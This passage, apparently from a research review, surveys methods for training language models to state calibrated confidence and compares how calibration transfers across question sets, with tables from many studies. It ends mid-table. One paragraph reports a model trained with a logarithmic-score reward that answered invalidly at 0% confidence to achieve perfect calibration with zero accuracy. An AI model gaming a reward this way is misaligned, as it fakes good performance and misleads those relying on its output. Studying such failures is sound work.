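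### The data curve

Kapoor and colleagues varied the training set from 200 examples to the full 20,000 and tested on the open questions. Training on 1,000 examples was enough to beat two methods that involve no training, one that asks the untrained model whether its answer is true and one that measures agreement among ten sampled answers. It also worked nearly as well as training on 20,000, though more data kept helping, with small gains after about 5,000.

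Ordinary sampling error would produce a curve of this shape. A thousand graded answers are enough to estimate a model's average accuracy to within about 3 percentage points, and grading 19,000 more narrows that margin by little more than 2 points, to 0.7.

Errors in grading can easily be larger than this. On five MMLU subjects, GPT-3.5 Turbo's estimate of a model's accuracy differed from that of human graders by 8.7 points on average, and by 14.8 points in the worst two subjects. Adding more examples from the same grader doesn't remove such an error. The error doesn't show up in the test results either, because the same grader marked the test answers.

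Newer models and harder questions seem to require more data. *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the earlier paper, trained a separate model to judge the answers of seven others, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. The study used 32,419 graded answers to questions from 20 benchmarks, and again took confidence from the probability of a "correct" token. Performance rose fastest up to 1,000 examples. It reached 91% of its final level with 2,000 examples and 96% with 5,000.

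If those percentages refer to AUROC, they make small training sets look more effective than they are. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, which is 56% of the 0.896 reached with the full data. Training on 2,000 examples gave about 80% of the full data's improvement over guessing, and 5,000 gave about 91%. In a separate test on text questions, AUROC was 0.690 with 500 text examples, 0.730 with 1,000 and 0.791 with 2,500, so 1,000 examples were clearly not enough there.

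### Keeping the model close to the original

The training also included a penalty for drifting from the original model, and calibration depended heavily on it. Kapoor and colleagues report these averages over the six models:

| Training | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 29.9% | 70.2% |
| With the penalty | 10.8% | 71.6% |

The penalty compares the probabilities *q* that the fine-tuned model gives to possible tokens with the original model's probabilities *p*. The usual measure of such a difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(*p*‖*q*), the average of log(*p*/*q*) over tokens drawn from *p*. It changes if *p* and *q* swap places, and neither direction worked well enough. Kapoor and colleagues therefore used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both models with their average *m* = (*p* + *q*)/2:

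JSD = ½ KL(*p*‖*m*) + ½ KL(*q*‖*m*).

The penalty barely changed AUROC but reduced ECE by about two thirds, probably because it limits memorization. Training ran for 10,000 steps of 32 examples, or roughly 16 passes through the full data, and a model that has memorized the grades will give probabilities close to 0 or 1. The late rise in ECE that Xie and colleagues found in answer probability fits this explanation. A thousand examples would be even easier to memorize, so the data curve may not apply to training without such a penalty.

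### Subjects and tasks missing from the training data

The training data contained almost no social science, but the LoRA + Prompt confidence was about as good on MMLU's social science questions as on its other subjects. Kapoor and colleagues estimated the proportion of social science using a classifier they trained on ten questions from each of the 57 MMLU subjects.

Writing code is much further from the training data. Three of the models attempted 62 easy programming problems, and a solution counted as right if it passed every test. The table compares each model's judgement of its own solutions before and after training. Both judgements are token probabilities after temperature scaling on the original question sets, which contained no code.

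| Model | Problems solved | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.2% | 0.41 → 0.46 | 0.57 → 0.80 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.4% | 0.70 → 0.21 | 0.66 → 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 21.0% | 0.53 → 0.56 | 0.47 → 0.70 |

AUROC rose by about 0.2 for all three models, but ECE improved only for Mistral 7B. Llama solved only two of the 62 problems (3.2%), so its AUROC is very uncertain. Its calibration was very poor, since always stating 0% confidence would have given an ECE of only 0.03.

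Kapoor and colleagues also tested their trained models on SelfAware, a set that includes both answerable questions and questions with no known answer. The models gave lower confidence on the questions with no known answer than untrained methods did, and were still calibrated on the answerable ones.

### Why the confidence carries over

Kapoor and colleagues considered two explanations. The model might recognize the kinds of question it often gets wrong, or it might judge whether a particular answer fits the question. To distinguish between them, they replaced the model's answers in the training data with wrong options but kept the original grades. The model could still learn from these data which questions it tended to get right, but not what distinguishes a right answer from a wrong one.

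The model trained this way did about as well as the probe, but much worse than the model trained on the real answers. So part of the result comes from recognizing difficult questions, and a good deal more comes from judging the answer. Hayes and colleagues found further evidence that the model judges answers, using 397 questions that some models had answered correctly and others incorrectly. When they compared only answers to the same question, which removes any difference in difficulty, the AUROC was still 0.726.

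A model does not seem to need special access to its own knowledge to judge whether an answer is right. Mistral 7B predicted which of Llama 2 7B's answers were right better than Llama 2 7B did. This suggests that confidence carries over to a new subject largely because the model can already judge answers there, so it may not carry over to subjects where the model knows too little to judge answers.

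### Many examples or many question sets

The data curve varies the number of examples but not the number of question sets. If the smaller samples kept the original mix, even the thousand-example sample had about 60 from each of 16 sets. A thousand examples from a single set could be much less useful.

Suppose a model's accuracy varies between question sets with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and we want to estimate its average accuracy over sets of this kind. With *m* sets and *N* graded answers in total, the variance of the estimate is about 15²/*m* + 50²/*N*, where 50 points is the standard deviation of a single grade when accuracy is near 50%. The typical error is the square root of this variance.

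| Graded answers | Question sets | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 15.1 points |
| 20,000 | 1 | 15.0 points |
| 1,000 | 16 | 4.1 points |
| 20,000 | 16 | 3.8 points |

Grading 20 times as many answers barely helps in either case, but spreading the same thousand answers over 16 sets reduces the error by almost three quarters.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, separately varied the number of datasets and the number of examples per dataset, and found that the number of datasets mattered more. They trained linear probes to tell correct statements and answers from incorrect ones. A probe trained only on TruthfulQA was right 82% of the time on that dataset but 54% on eight others, where guessing gives 50%. Training on 41 datasets raised accuracy to about 70% on kinds of task absent from the training data. About ten examples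 per dataset, or some 400 in all, were enough for good results. However, the study measured accuracy rather than calibration, and most of the wrong answers were multiple-choice options or written by GPT-4 Turbo, not mistakes made by the model being probed.

Researchers disagree about why variety helps. Liu and colleagues suggest that the activations may contain one general direction for truth, which a probe can find only if its training data are varied enough. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found instead that the directions for different tasks are nearly perpendicular, and that probes carry over better between tasks that use overlapping parts of the activations. If so, varied training helps by covering more kinds of task, and a probe could still fail on a really new one. *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators* (2025) raises a practical objection,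 that collecting many datasets is expensive even if each supplies only a few examples.

Hayes and colleagues' results fit the idea that coverage matters. When they left five benchmarks at a time out of the training data, AUROC was 0.875 on those benchmarks and 0.877 on the others. But the training data nearly always still included another benchmark from the same domain. Leaving out whole domains lowered AUROC and gave an ECE of 0.271. Platt scaling with about 100 graded answers from the missing domain reduced the ECE to 0.050 but could not restore the lost AUROC.

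Each example helped less when it came from a different kind of task. Adding all 17,778 graded answers about images to 1,000 about text raised the AUROC on text questions from 0.730 to 0.789. Adding 1,500 more text examples instead had almost the same effect.

Variety in the models that supply the answers matters too. Training on answers from four strong models gave an average AUROC of 0.649 on answers from eleven unseen models. Adding answers from the weaker GPT-5-mini raised it to 0.778, while the training set grew by only about a quarter, from 19,505 to 24,089 answers. More data had nearly stopped helping by that size, so the extra examples can hardly explain the gain.

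*Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) reports that its training data covered unseen tasks much better after growing from two models and five datasets to three models and ten datasets. The number of examples and their variety rose together, so the study doesn't separate their effects.

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, replaced most correctness grades with a signal that needs no reference answers. Their method, EliCal, first trains a model on about 560,000 questions to predict how often its sampled answers agree with its main answer. It then uses correctness grades for only 1,000 questions to turn predicted agreement into predicted accuracy. This gave about 98% of the performance achieved with grades for all 560,000 questions, and it did better than training on the grades alone on MMLU, which was not in the training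 data. The 1,000 grades were enough only because of the much larger first stage, which took 20 sampled answers per question. A small added output layer produces the confidence before the model answers, so this is again not stated confidence.

### Does the figure hold for stated confidence?

Kapoor and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the model to judge answers, using a token probability as its confidence, and rescaled that probability with additional graded examples. The original model still answers the questions, so the training can't change the answers, but this setup avoids the harder task of having one model answer and state a calibrated confidence. They tested written confidence only in models that hadn't been fine-tuned for confidence. There, it ranked answers about as well as their weaker trained methods but was poorly calibrated even after temperature scaling.

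A model trained to make yes-or-no judgements may be worse at writing its confidence as a number. When Hayes and colleagues had their trained model write a probability, instead of reading the probability from its yes and no tokens, AUROC fell from 0.859 to 0.749. The model had practised only the yes-or-no answer, so this result is weak evidence of how well training directly on written numbers could work.

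Methods that train stated confidence have used very different amounts of data. The figures for LACIE and SaySelf, two earlier methods, come from a comparison by Li and colleagues, who retrained both on HotpotQA.

| Method | Training questions from | Questions | Sampled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSFT (Jang and colleagues) | GSM8K | about 750 | about 7,500 |
| ConfTuner (Li and colleagues) | HotpotQA | 2,000 | 2,000 |
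| LACIE | HotpotQA | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| SaySelf | HotpotQA | 90,000 | 9,000,000 |
| Supervised stage of Wang and colleagues | Mathematics problems | 11,539 | at least 577,000 |

The last figure comes from sampling 50 answers per question. Wang and colleagues then selected 34,900 answers for the supervised stage, 349 for each of 100 confidence targets, and continued with reinforcement learning.

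A few thousand graded answers can therefore be enough for stated confidence, at least on questions like those in training. Li and colleagues found that ConfTuner's results levelled off at 2,000 examples. On HotpotQA itself, its ECE with Llama 3.1 8B was 0.04, compared with 0.34 for SaySelf, which used 4,500 times as many answers. How much the model learns from each answer matters more than the number of answers. ConfTuner's efficiency probably comes partly from its loss, which adjusts the probabilities of all the confidence numbers at once. Most methods instead train the model to write one particular number after each answer, so their training data have to cover the whole scale.

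Each of the five methods in the table was trained on a single question set or subject. The evidence that variety matters more than the number of examples comes from probes and token probabilities, and none of these studies tested whether this holds for stated confidence.

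## New subjects and new kinds of task

Training a model on several question sets at once is an obvious way to prepare it for new subjects. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) tried this with GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*. They used the agreement-based targets described earlier, with ten sampled answers per question.

The training questions came from MMLU-Pro (college-level multiple choice in 14 fields, mostly with ten options), GSM8K and TriviaQA (trivia questions with short free-form answers). Steyvers and colleagues kept three other sets for testing. Their version of TruthfulQA offers one correct answer and one popular misconception. MetaMedQA describes clinical cases and includes "none of the above" and "I don't know" among its six options. LegalBench tests legal reasoning. Medicine and law were not entirely new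 to the models, since MMLU-Pro covers health and law.

All figures are for stated confidence, before and after training on the three sets together.

| Model | Question set | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | MMLU-Pro (in training) | 30% → 33% | 0.61 → 0.04 | 0.52 → 0.67 |
| | GSM8K (in training) | 21% → 20% | 0.75 → 0.06 | 0.53 → 0.77 |
| | TriviaQA (in training) | 49% → 48% | 0.42 → 0.08 | 0.75 → 0.86 |
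| | TruthfulQA | 81% → 78% | 0.10 → 0.18 | 0.67 → 0.73 |
| | MetaMedQA | 69% → 68% | 0.23 → 0.18 | 0.71 → 0.75 |
| | LegalBench | 58% → 62% | 0.33 → 0.20 | 0.58 → 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | MMLU-Pro (in training) | 38% → 43% | 0.54 → 0.06 | 0.51 → 0.71 |
| | GSM8K (in training) | 30% → 26% | 0.66 → 0.05 | 0.62 → 0.84 |
| | TriviaQA (in training) | 64% → 67% | 0.27 → 0.08 | 0.73 → 0.76 |
| | TruthfulQA | 80% → 82% | 0.08 → 0.18 | 0.66 → 0.67 |
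| | MetaMedQA | 62% → 62% | 0.27 → 0.09 | 0.54 → 0.71 |
| | LegalBench | 56% → 52% | 0.34 → 0.08 | 0.60 → 0.64 |

On new questions from the training sets, both models reached an ECE between 0.04 and 0.08. On the three new sets, GPT-4.1-mini's ECE was 0.18 to 0.20, while Llama's was nearly as good on two of them as on the training sets. AUROC rose on every set, but among the new sets the rise was statistically significant only on MetaMedQA for both models and on TruthfulQA for GPT-4.1-mini.

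### Where the high starting errors come from

The ECE of 0.75 on school mathematics is partly due to the experiment's design. The models often gave the same answer in all ten samples, so Steyvers and colleagues removed many of those questions to spread the training targets more evenly. They thinned out the test questions in the same way, which made the test much harder. The accuracy of GPT-4.1-mini's most frequent answer fell from 54% on the full set to 31% on the thinned set for MMLU-Pro, from 46% to 23% for GSM8K, and from 84% to 56% for TriviaQA. Even 46% is very low for GSM8K. The older GPT-4 got more than 90% right when it reasoned step by step, but GPT-4.1-mini had to reply with only an integer.

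The untrained models also stated almost the same confidence whatever the subject. When a model is overconfident throughout, its ECE equals its mean confidence minus its accuracy, so its mean confidence is the sum of its accuracy and ECE. In the table's 12 rows, the starting accuracy and ECE add up to between 0.88 and 0.96. Both models therefore stated about 90% confidence on everything, and the starting ECE mostly shows how far accuracy fell below 90%. If GPT-4.1-mini had stated the same confidence on the full sets, its ECE would have been about 0.4 on MMLU-Pro, 0.5 on GSM8K and less than 0.1 on TriviaQA, leaving little to correct on ordinary trivia questions.

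### Better ranking with worse calibration

The models got about 80% of the TruthfulQA questions right, so their habitual 90% confidence was already close to their accuracy. Training improved GPT-4.1-mini's ranking of its answers, raising AUROC from 0.67 to 0.73, but its ECE also rose, from 0.10 to 0.18. Llama's ECE rose from 0.08 to 0.18. The paper does not mark either increase as statistically significant, but chance is a less likely explanation because ECE rose in both models.

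The accuracy in training probably explains the increase. Judging by the size of each training set, GPT-4.1-mini was right on about 32% of the questions it was trained on. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA was 78%, and a base-rate shift that large would leave even a perfectly trained model underconfident. The model still adjusted a good deal. Its mean confidence on TruthfulQA was at least 60%, because ECE is never smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy. Had it stated 32% for every answer, its ECE would have been 0.46 on TruthfulQA, 0.36 on MetaMedQA and 0.30 on LegalBench. The actual values were 0.18, 0.18 and 0.20, so the model had learned more than to state a lower number out of habit.

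Llama's results fit the same explanation. Its calibration error was largest on TruthfulQA, where its accuracy was furthest above that of the training sets. GPT-4.1-mini's results do not fit as well, because its ECE was largest on LegalBench, where its accuracy was closest to that of the training sets. Something besides the base rate must have changed there, and an AUROC of only 0.63 suggests that the model was poor at distinguishing right legal answers from wrong ones.

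Removing easy questions from the training set probably made the problem worse. Each target was correct for its level of agreement, but a model that can judge only roughly how much its own answers agree will lean towards the average training target, which the removal had lowered. A developer who wants calibrated confidence in ordinary use should therefore be wary of removing easy questions, or check the trained model on a graded sample with the natural mix of questions.

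Steyvers and colleagues also added a second exercise, in which the model picks which of two questions it is more likely to get right. This lowered GPT-4.1-mini's ECE on the three new sets to between 0.13 and 0.15.

Ranking also carried over better than calibration in a study from 2022, the year of the first work on stated confidence. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues trained models to predict, before proposing an answer, whether they would answer a question correctly. These predictions partly carried over to new tasks but were poorly calibrated there. They came from an added output layer, so they were internal estimates, not stated confidence.

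### From one question set to another

Steyvers and colleagues also trained each model on one set at a time and tested it on the other two, which shows how well training on a single set carries over to others.

| Tested on | Trained on | GPT-4.1-mini, ECE | GPT-4.1-mini, AUROC | Llama, ECE | Llama, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Nothing | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| | MMLU-Pro | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.06 | 0.73 |
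| | GSM8K | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| GSM8K | Nothing | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| | GSM8K | 0.04 | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.83 |
| | MMLU-Pro | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| TriviaQA | Nothing | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.08 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.74 |
| | MMLU-Pro | 0.04 | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.76 |
| | GSM8K | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.74 |

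ECE fell in all 12 transfers, but AUROC is the better guide here because starting confidence was about 90%, and almost any training on hard questions would have lowered ECE. Training on GSM8K raised GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC on that dataset by 0.23, for example, while training on either of the other sets raised it by only 0.08 to 0.10. Transfer from GSM8K to MMLU-Pro kept more than half of the possible gain in both models, perhaps because MMLU-Pro also has mathematics questions.

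Trivia was the worst preparation for mathematics. After training on TriviaQA, Llama's AUROC on GSM8K had not improved and its ECE was still 0.51. Its accuracy was 27%, so its mean confidence could have been as high as 78%, which is above its accuracy on the trivia questions. GPT-4.1-mini ended with a lower ECE of 0.38, but its accuracy on GSM8K dropped from 21% to 6%. TriviaQA was also the smallest training set, with 800 questions for GPT-4.1-mini compared with 2,000 from each of the others, so the subject may not be the only reason for the poor results.

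Training on MMLU-Pro, by contrast, gave both models a lower ECE on trivia than training on trivia did. MMLU-Pro's questions cover many fields, so this result fits the earlier finding that varied data help probes and token probabilities. It is only weak evidence that varied data also help stated confidence, because the training sets also differed in size, difficulty and answer format. Steyvers and colleagues did not report how models trained on a single set performed on TruthfulQA, MetaMedQA and LegalBench, which would have shown what the mixture added.

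### ConfTuner and its guarantee

ConfTuner, the method of Li and colleagues, needs no agreement scores, and its loss, the weighted average of Brier scores described earlier, comes with a proof. Suppose an answer has a true chance *η* of being right, and the model gives probability *q*ᵢ to writing the number *c*ᵢ. The expected loss is then

Σ *q*ᵢ (*c*ᵢ − *η*)² + *η*(1 − *η*).

The last term does not depend on which number the model chooses. The sum is a weighted average of squared distances from the true value *η*, so it is smallest when all the weight is on the smallest distance. The model therefore does best by always writing the number nearest to *η*.

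This guarantee covers the questions the model is trained on. The loss doesn't determine what the model will write on an unfamiliar subject, so only experiments can show whether the skill carries over. Li and colleagues trained three models on HotpotQA and measured the ECE of their stated confidence on four other datasets. One of these, StrategyQA, contains questions that don't spell out the reasoning steps needed to answer them.

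| Question set | Llama 3.1, 8B | Qwen2.5, 7B | Ministral, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (in training) | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.63 → 0.42 | 0.68 → 0.10 |
| GSM8K | 0.19 → 0.13 | 0.13 → 0.13 | 0.29 → 0.21 |
| TriviaQA | 0.19 → 0.04 | 0.43 → 0.35 | 0.37 → 0.17 |
| StrategyQA | 0.15 → 0.14 | 0.22 → 0.18 | 0.28 → 0.18 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.38 → 0.20 | 0.48 → 0.35 | 0.57 → 0.27 |

Li and colleagues also report higher AUROC on the new sets. Their average ECE for each model includes HotpotQA, the training set, which makes transfer look stronger than it was. For Llama, this average fell by 61%, from 0.28 to 0.11, but over the four unseen sets alone it fell by 45%, from 0.23 to 0.13. On those four sets, ECE fell by 45% for Ministral and 19% for Qwen. Qwen's ECE was still 0.42 on HotpotQA after training, so its smaller reduction doesn't really show a failure to transfer.

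The benefit also varied by task. Averaged over the three models, ECE fell by 43% on both TriviaQA and TruthfulQA but by only 23% on GSM8K and StrategyQA, partly because it had less room to fall on those two. Qwen gained nothing on GSM8K. On StrategyQA, averaging Qwen's stated confidence over three prompts, which needs no training, worked better than training (ECE of 0.12 against 0.18).

Calibration on TruthfulQA improved here but got worse in the experiments of Steyvers and colleagues, because their models' initial calibration differed. Before training, Li and colleagues' models had an ECE of 0.38 to 0.57 on their version of the test, while Steyvers and colleagues' models, which chose between two options, had about 0.10. Training lowered stated confidence in both studies, which helps a very overconfident model but can hurt one that is already close to well calibrated. The final ECEs were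 similar, at 0.20 for ConfTuner with Llama and 0.18 for both of Steyvers and colleagues' models.

### Making confidence depend on the answer

A model that ignores its own answer when it states its confidence can learn only which questions are hard. Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, found that models not trained to state confidence nearly ignore their answers. They gave Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B the same question with different answers and compared the probabilities the models assigned to each confidence level. For most pairs of answers, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between these probabilities was less than 0.1, out of a maximum of 0.69.

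Their method, also called ADVICE, trains the model on pairs of correct and wrong answers. To build the pairs, they took 4,000 TriviaQA questions, kept those the model answered correctly, and sampled a wrong answer to each from the same model. This left about 1,000 to 2,000 pairs. The loss trains the model to give the two answers different confidence, to give the correct one higher confidence, and to make the two average confidences add up to 100%. A further term preserves the model's ability to answer.

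Seo and colleagues tested the result on MMLU and on LogiQA, a set of logic questions, and compared it with ConfTuner. Each cell below gives ECE, then AUROC.

| Model | Question set | Untrained | ConfTuner | ADVICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | TriviaQA | 0.17 / 0.56 | 0.05 / 0.66 | 0.10 / 0.77 |
| | MMLU | 0.27 / 0.51 | 0.14 / 0.58 | 0.09 / 0.69 |
| | LogiQA | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.29 / 0.54 | 0.23 / 0.58 |
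| Mistral, 7B | TriviaQA | 0.33 / 0.52 | 0.08 / 0.80 | 0.15 / 0.75 |
| | MMLU | 0.35 / 0.52 | 0.36 / 0.71 | 0.29 / 0.63 |
| | LogiQA | 0.52 / 0.52 | 0.25 / 0.63 | 0.36 / 0.59 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | TriviaQA | 0.22 / 0.53 | 0.06 / 0.83 | 0.06 / 0.77 |
| | MMLU | 0.21 / 0.50 | 0.11 / 0.76 | 0.06 / 0.66 |
| | LogiQA | 0.39 / 0.51 | 0.18 / 0.71 | 0.12 / 0.58 |

Mistral with ConfTuner is the clearest case of ranking that transfers without calibration. On MMLU, its AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.71, while its ECE stayed at about 0.36. The gap between its average confidence and its accuracy was also 0.36, so nearly all the confidence levels were off in the same direction. A correction fitted on a small graded sample could therefore have removed much of the error.

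Seo and colleagues count 19 wins for ADVICE over ConfTuner in 24 comparisons on the two new sets, across four measures and three models, but the figures in their main table show 16. Eight of the 16 come from Llama, for which they used a published ConfTuner model trained on HotpotQA instead of TriviaQA. For Mistral and Gemma, where both methods were trained on TriviaQA, ConfTuner had the higher AUROC on every set. ADVICE did better on calibration in most cases, though not for Mistral on LogiQA.

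Some of that calibration comes from lowering confidence across the board. With Llama, Seo and colleagues tried a version that rewards only the difference in confidence between the two answers, plus a term that preserves the ability to answer. Its ECE was 0.06 on TriviaQA and 0.21 on MMLU. When they also required the two confidences to sum to 100%, ECE rose to 0.20 on TriviaQA and fell to 0.06 on MMLU. Lowering every confidence by about 20 points would produce this pattern. The requirement suits the training pairs, where half the answers are wrong by construction, but Llama answers more than three quarters of TriviaQA questions correctly. The apparent improvement in transfer to MMLU therefore comes with worse calibration on TriviaQA, the training set. The full method falls in between, with an ECE of 0.10 on TriviaQA and 0.09 on MMLU.

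The Brier scores confirm that the useful part of the transfer is modest. On MMLU, ADVICE scored 0.207 with Llama and 0.186 with Gemma, a little better than the 0.220 and 0.198 from always giving the model's true accuracy as its confidence. On LogiQA, both models did worse than that constant. With an AUROC of 0.58 there, confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones, so even good calibration could improve little on the constant.

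Even so, the trained models' stated confidence does seem to depend on their answers. When Seo and colleagues replaced the answer with meaningless padding, the trained models' stated confidence fell sharply, while the untrained models they examined stayed overconfident. Kapoor and colleagues similarly found, for token probabilities, that much of the transfer comes from judging the particular answer.

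CogAlign changes the confidence target instead. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Sampling to Cognition*, argue that the share of correct samples misses an important difference between a model that always makes the same mistake and one that guesses differently each time. If all ten samples give the same wrong answer, their target is 25%, and it falls towards zero as the wrong answers become more varied. If six are right and four give the same wrong answer, the target is 60%. It rises to about 66% if the four wrong answers all differ, because no single wrong answer is then nearly as common as the right one.

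These targets are never lower than the share of correct samples, so they are not ordinary estimates of accuracy, but they gave better results. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on TriviaQA and CommonsenseQA. On test questions from these two sets, the untrained models had an ECE of 0.265 for Llama and 0.273 for Mistral. Training with the share of correct samples as the target reduced ECE to 0.102 and 0.148, and training with these targets reduced it to 0.075 and 0.078.

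They also tested CogAlign on ScienceQA, SportQA, StrategyQA and ARC-Challenge, none of which were in the training data. In the headline averages, ECE fell from 0.254 to 0.064 and AUROC rose from 0.565 to 0.673. If these averages weight both models and all six sets equally, ECE was about 0.06 on the unseen sets, slightly lower than on the familiar ones. This is the best transfer of calibration among these methods, but the tests cover new subjects more than new kinds of task, because the training and test sets both consist of short questions that depend on knowledge.

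A model's stated confidence may also fail to drop when a whole subject is hard for it. Wang and colleagues compared mean stated confidence with accuracy across question sets. Adding the supervised stage to one of their reinforcement learning methods raised the rank correlation between the two from 0.62 to 0.98 over eight mathematics sets, leaving only one neighbouring pair out of order. Over eight general reasoning sets outside the training data, the correlation rose from 0.55 to 0.64. With only eight sets, a correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant, so there is little evidence that the model's confidence reflected which unfamiliar subjects were hard for it.

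### Longer texts

In all the tests so far, the model gives one answer and one number. A biography or a medical explanation contains many claims, each with its own chance of being true, so a single percentage at the end would give little information about any of them. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, call a model calibrated if people who read its text can then give calibrated probabilities for the answers to related questions. This definition avoids the need to grade each claim.

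"Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations" first fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to include statements such as "I estimate a 30% chance" in its paragraphs. It then used reinforcement learning to reward texts that led a simulated reader to better probabilities. The gain in calibration carried over to scientific and biomedical questions and to writing biographies, a task absent from the training. This gain is not directly comparable with the expected calibration error (ECE) of a stated number, because it also depends on the reader, who can make up for a vague phrase or misread a precise one.

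### Reasoning and retrieval

*Confidence is Not Universal* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to Jang and colleagues' GSM8K study, makes the strongest claim against general transfer. It divides tasks into two types, reasoning tasks, in which the model has to work out the answer, and retrieval tasks, in which it has to find or copy the answer. Confidence training on one reasoning task helped on other reasoning tasks, often without loss of accuracy, and training on one retrieval task helped on other retrieval tasks. Training on retrieval did not carry over to reasoning, and supervision from the other type made both calibration and accuracy worse.

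The explanation in *Confidence is Not Universal* is that confidence means something different in each family. Suppose a question requires finding a figure in a report and then calculating with it. If the model has a 90% chance of finding the right figure and a 60% chance of then calculating correctly, its answer will be right about 54% of the time. A model that has practised only on look-up questions has learned to judge only the first step, so it will state a confidence nearer 90%. The paper therefore separates uncertainty about reasoning from uncertainty about where the evidence is. With this division, ordinary supervised fine-tuning was enough to restore transfer between the families.

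Earlier work by Jang and colleagues suggests why accuracy could suffer as well. After confidence training, the small Llama checked its own work in about 20% of its answers to GSM8K questions, compared with less than 1.5% before, and its least confident answers were nearly five times as long as those of the untrained model. Checking and longer working help with mathematics, but a model has little chance to learn them from look-up questions, and training on such questions might even discourage long working. When the researchers asked for the confidence before the reasoning rather than after, accuracy fell below that of the untrained model, so confidence training can do harm if it interferes with the reasoning.

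The effect of tool use on calibration also depends on the tool. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) examined the stated confidence of agents, which are models that call other programs to complete a task. Web search made them severely overconfident, which the paper attributes to noise in the retrieved information. Running code reduced miscalibration because the result gives definite feedback on the reasoning. The same stated confidence can therefore need a different correction depending on which tool the agent used.

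The positive studies only partly contradict the claim. Steyvers and colleagues got good results on medicine and law because their models had trained on trivia, mathematics and academic questions together. When they trained GPT-4.1-mini on trivia alone, it lost 15 points of accuracy on mathematics, as the claim predicts. But Llama lost only about 3 points in the same experiment, and calibration improved in both models from a very poor start.

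Mixed training cannot explain the results for ConfTuner or ADVICE, each of which used a single training set. Training with ConfTuner on HotpotQA did not worsen calibration on school mathematics in any of the three models, although the gains were smaller than on trivia. Training with ADVICE on trivia lowered ECE on logic in all three models and did not reduce accuracy in the two for which Seo and colleagues report it. However, AUROC rose by only about 0.07 on logic, compared with 0.11 to 0.18 on MMLU. These results support the weaker claim that confidence training helps less when the new task requires a different kind of work.

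The comparison is not exact, because the studies divide tasks differently. Steyvers and colleagues removed the accompanying passages from TriviaQA, so their models had to answer from memory. The models also answered mathematics questions without writing out their working. Neither condition is close to searching a document or reasoning at length, where the two kinds of uncertainty should differ most.

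The same experiments do show that a single confidence scale can work for quite different tasks if the training covers them. On GSM8K, GPT-4.1-mini had an ECE of 0.04 and an AUROC of 0.76 after training on that set alone, and 0.06 and 0.77 after training on mathematics, trivia and academic questions together. Its results on trivia after the mixed training were at least as good as after training on trivia alone. A developer who can collect graded examples of both reasoning and retrieval should therefore first try mixing them, before resorting to teaching the model to report two kinds of confidence.

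## Training with a scoring-rule reward

Reinforcement learning needs only a reward for the answer and confidence that the model produces, whereas most of the supervised methods described so far need a confidence target for each answer before training starts. Damani and colleagues call their version RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between the stated confidence and that outcome. At 90% confidence, a right answer gets a reward of 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, and a wrong one gets 0 − 0.81 = −0.81.

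### Why the true probability earns the most

For an answer with a true chance *p* of being right and a stated confidence *c*, the expected reward is *p* minus the expected Brier score given earlier:

*p* − [*p*(1 − *p*) + (*c* − *p*)²]
= *p*² − (*c* − *p*)².

As before, the model earns the most on average by stating the true probability *p* that its answer is right. Its average reward is then *p*², so an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 and one with a 30% chance earns 0.09. The model therefore can't gain by choosing a worse answer whose confidence is easier to calibrate.

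Some proper scoring rules lack this second property. If the penalty is the logarithmic score, an answer with a 30% chance of being right gets an average reward of about −0.31 even when the model states 30% confidence, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets 0. Damani and colleagues showed this with a guessing game in which the model was often very uncertain. The model trained with the logarithmic score gave an invalid answer with 0% confidence nearly every time, so it had perfect calibration and zero accuracy. The model trained with the squared error kept guessing, was right 34% of the time, and had an ECE of 0.02. On ordinary questions, the model trained with the logarithmic score did not collapse in this way, so the risk depends on the task.

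Like ConfTuner's guarantee, this proof covers only the training questions. It shows that the best number maximizes the reward, but not that training will find that number.

### From HotpotQA to six other question sets

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. For a third of the questions, they removed one of the two paragraphs needed for the answer, and for another third they removed both, so the model often had to guess. The model wrote its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and then its confidence. The comparison included the classifier introduced earlier, which is a separate model and does not produce stated confidence.

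| Method | HotpotQA, accuracy | HotpotQA, ECE | HotpotQA, AUROC | New sets, accuracy | New sets, ECE | New sets, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
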